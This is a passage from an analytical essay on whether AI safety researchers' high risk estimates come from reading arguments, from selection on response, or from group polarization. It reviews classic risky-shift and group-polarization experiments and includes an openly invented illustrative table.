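The table follows 1,000 imaginary researchers who all start at 5% and read the same book alone. Every number in it is invented.

| Response to the book | People | Estimate afterwards | Chance of joining the AI safety community | Number who join |
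|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rise | 30 | 35% | 1 in 2 | 15 |
| No change | 960 | 5% | 1 in 192 | 5 |
| Fall | 10 | 1% | None | 0 |

The mean estimate of the 1,000 rises from 5% to 5.86%, a shift too small for most experiments to detect. A group of 50 readers would have a 22% chance of including nobody whose estimate moved a lot. But the 20 people who join have a mean estimate of 27.5% and a median of 35%, even though none of the 1,000 has discussed AI with anyone. Three quarters of those who join can truthfully say that a book changed their mind.

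This is selection on response. In ordinary selection, the 30 people would already have estimated 35% before they opened the book, and reading it would have changed nobody's estimate. Both kinds of selection produce the same community. A before-and-after study could distinguish them only if it was large enough to include several of the 30 and somebody later checked who had joined the community.

The existing results are consistent with there being many such readers. If 3% of the people in the main AI Impacts round had raised their estimates by 30 points, they would account for 0.9 of the 1.3-point average rise. At Harvard, at least one person moved up two ranges or more, and one BlueDot participant went from 10% to 50% in three sessions. But large rises only matter here if they last and are more common than large falls, and nobody has established either.

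Selection on response would also affect how much weight outsiders should give to the community's estimates. If every reader judges the book honestly but with some error, and those who judge it most favourably join, their average estimate will be too high, for the same reason that the winner of an auction has often overestimated the item's value. Alternatively, the 30 may have understood something that the other 970 missed. The numbers in the table fit both explanations equally well.

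### What discussion adds to reading

*The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) counts more than 200 studies that found group polarization and describes two main explanations for it.

According to persuasive-arguments theory, each member of a group knows some of the arguments, and most of these favour the side the member already leans towards. Discussion pools these arguments, so everybody leaves with more reasons for the same view. According to social-comparison theory, people like to be a little further than average in the direction their group admires. When they find out the others are further along than they had assumed, they shift their own views further in that direction.

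If group discussion changes people's estimates only through the arguments they hear, someone who reads those arguments alone should move about as far as someone who discusses them, and the distinction between exposure and group polarization largely disappears. Exposure alone should have little effect if people change their estimates because they compare their views with those of others in the group.

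In *The Roles of Information, Discussion, and Consensus in Group Risk Taking*, Wallach and Kogan (1964) tried to separate the effect of discussion from that of learning what one's peers had chosen. A later experiment by St. Jean (1970), in *Information and Interaction in Group Risk Taking*, is more useful here because it gave people the arguments both with and without a group. St. Jean asked 120 students for advice on six dilemmas. In one, a low-ranked chess player facing the tournament favourite could try a deceptive move that would either win quickly or almost certainly lose. For each dilemma, students gave the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risky option, from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10.

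Some students then met in groups of five. Others worked alone, reading word-for-word transcripts of earlier group discussions and listing considerations that the group had missed. The table gives the average shift towards risk, summed over the six dilemmas.

| What students received | In a group | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and exact positions | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Arguments without exact positions | 5.1 | 2.1 |
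| Exact positions only | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| An unrelated puzzle | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Once the shifts of students who worked on the puzzle are subtracted, reading the arguments alone produced about 40% of the effect of discussing them. Exchanging positions in a group produced 17% of that effect, and reading other people's positions alone produced none. Leaving exact positions out of the discussion made little difference.

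The 40% is very imprecise because each condition had only 15 students, and so each group condition had only three groups. Calculated from St. Jean's figures, the 95% confidence interval for the solitary shift of 2.3 runs from about zero to 4.7, or from almost none of the group effect to most of it. But St. Jean describes a study by Kogan and Wallach that had a similar result. People who listened to recordings of group discussions shifted towards risk, but consistently less than the people who had taken part.

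In another experiment, reported in *Information weighting, familiarization, and the risky shift*, 160 people worked on similar dilemmas alone or in groups of five, and some had to come up with arguments only in favour of the risky option. The people who did this alone shifted as much as those who did it in groups, so the shift from working alone was about 100% of the group shift. Having to invent arguments probably has more effect than reading somebody else's, and the people working alone couldn't drift into thinking about the other side.

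### Can people learn positions without hearing them?

It is hard to have people discuss a question without revealing their positions. *Discussion arguments, information about others' responses, and risky shift* (Myers, Wong and Murdoch, 1971) compared groups that only exchanged positions, groups that discussed the arguments without stating their positions, and groups that did both. The shifts were 0.33, 0.96 and 0.53 chances out of ten, respectively, so exchanging positions produced about a third of the effect of discussing arguments. Adding positions to the discussion seemed to reduce its effect, which neither theory predicts, but none of the differences between the three conditions was statistically significant.

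Myers and colleagues also asked people to guess the others' initial answers. Those who had discussed only the arguments guessed slightly better than chance, and they had correctly noticed that their peers were further in the favoured direction than they had thought. So people can compare themselves with their peers even when a discussion bans numbers. The same is probably true of reading, since someone who reads a book on AI risk by themselves also learns that its author is very worried, and perhaps that several famous scientists are.

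The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, who developed persuasive-arguments theory in the 1970s, ran experiments that exposed people to new arguments without revealing who held which view. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977), they concluded that arguments are enough to explain polarization, and that comparing one's views with other people's is neither necessary nor sufficient. They were replying to Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who thought that comparison motivates people to shift their views and arguments make the shift easier. According to Brauer and colleagues, other experimenters produced polarization just by showing people how others had answered. In a 1986 review of the dispute, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute and that arguments usually have the larger effect.

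*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* tested the theories by dividing each group into two camps of similar size. The camps should move apart if people shift by comparing themselves with their own side, and together if they respond to arguments. Among 455 students, the camps mostly moved together. The AI sceptics and their concerned counterparts hardly converged, although they had eight weeks to exchange arguments. Persuasive-arguments theory can explain this if most of them had heard the other side's case before the project started, because the theory predicts that only unfamiliar arguments change people's minds.

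### Saying it yourself

Brauer and colleagues noticed that earlier experiments on discussion had not separated the effect of talking from that of listening. They put 140 students into groups of four whose members broadly agreed on five political issues, such as a national health care system. The students met in pairs for a minute at a time, and a schedule set how often each student stated a view on an issue and how often they heard one.

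Students' attitudes ended up about one point more extreme on the issues they had discussed than on the others, on a scale that ran 14 points either side of neutral. Each time a student stated a view, it became 0.09 points more extreme. Each additional person they heard from added 0.21 points, a borderline statistically significant result, but hearing more statements made no reliable difference.

On average, students stated their view on an issue 2.6 times and heard about it from 1.4 people. At those rates, repeating their own view would account for about a quarter of the polarization, and hearing from different people for about 30%. Both shares are rough, and nearly half of the polarization remains unexplained.

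Stating a view had more effect in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. Brauer and colleagues confirmed this in a second experiment by telling some groups to use each other's arguments and others to avoid doing so. A community whose members regularly discuss the same few essays and compare their p(doom) seems to offer ideal conditions for this effect.

But part of the effect doesn't require a group. Brauer and colleagues cite research in which people's attitudes became more extreme when they thought about something for longer. Someone who reads one book about AI risk and then thinks about it every night for a year may raise their estimate without any discussion or new evidence. An experiment that measures estimates a few minutes after people read an article would not capture this.

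In a more recent study, *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) found that information changed more opinions when a group delivered it. Each of 34 Penn State students discussed the firing of the university's football coach with a group of people who were working for the researchers and who all opposed the student's view. Another 24 students were a control group. They report that 33% of participants in the discussions changed their opinion because of information that the group delivered, 10% because of social pressure alone and 10% because of information alone, so each 10% represents about three people. This was also an experiment on conformity, in which people moved towards a majority that disagreed with them, so it may resemble an outsider's first months at an AI safety organisation more than conversations among people who are already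 worried.

### How much of this applies to AI risk?

Most of these experiments measured preferences about risk rather than estimates of it. When a student accepts a 3 in 10 chance for the chess player, no fact makes that answer right or wrong. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* covers eleven mostly West German experiments, some of which did look at probability estimates, and interprets them using the same two theories. But learning other people's answers should matter more when a question has a true answer, because a 30% estimate from several careful colleagues is some evidence about the risk, while their willingness to take risks in chess is no reason to change one's own.

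If St. Jean's ratio did carry over, discussion would be about 2.5 times as effective as reading. In the basic model with r = 0.5, news items alone raise a researcher's estimate from 5% to 12%. With 2.5 times the effect on the log odds, the estimate would level off at 38%, well above the community's median. Discussion would need to be only 1.6 times as effective as reading to raise the estimate to 20%. A fairly modest group effect could therefore account for the part of the community's estimates that exposure doesn't explain.

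Even if exposure alone produced the community's estimates, they could still be rational. Proietti's *Understanding Group Polarization with Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* uses a formal model to show that polarization can arise when people update their beliefs in simple, rational ways on the arguments they hear. If five people each know a different good reason to worry, they should all worry more after sharing them. But they would be wrong to ignore the fact that a group of worried people was always going to produce more reasons for worry than against it.

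### The case for exposure alone

Members of the AI safety community have had much more exposure to arguments about AI risk than anyone in an experiment. Many have read several books and hundreds of posts over the years, including replies to most of the objections they could think of. Measured in log odds, a single news item shifted estimates by almost a third of the amount needed to take a researcher from 5% to 20%. If half of what people learn lasts for months, regular reading could produce the rest of that shift.

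Exposure also doesn't need to change most people's estimates. The community is tiny compared with the number of people who have come across the arguments, so a strong response from a few in every hundred would be enough to fill it. The small average shifts in the experiments are consistent with this. In laboratory studies, people who encountered or thought of arguments on their own shifted at least part of the distance that groups did, while learning other people's positions without the arguments had little effect.

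### The case against

The large shifts come from newcomers, many of whom had no firm estimate to begin with, and from studies without a control group. The effect seems to shrink quickly as people learn more, but it would have to persist to produce a long climb from 5% to 20%. The optimistic version of the model reaches 20% only if every monthly article counts as new evidence.

People who read about AI risk for years will also encounter many objections like those in the AI Impacts polls, unless they read only writers who are worried about AI. Reading only those writers is usually a choice, so selection would again help explain their estimates.

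Selection on response can resolve most of these difficulties, but then exposure alone no longer explains the estimates. If 30 readers in 1,000 respond strongly, exposure explains why those 30 are worried, but not why the other 970 read the same book and became no more worried. It also gives little reason to expect that AI researchers in general would reach 20% if they read more.
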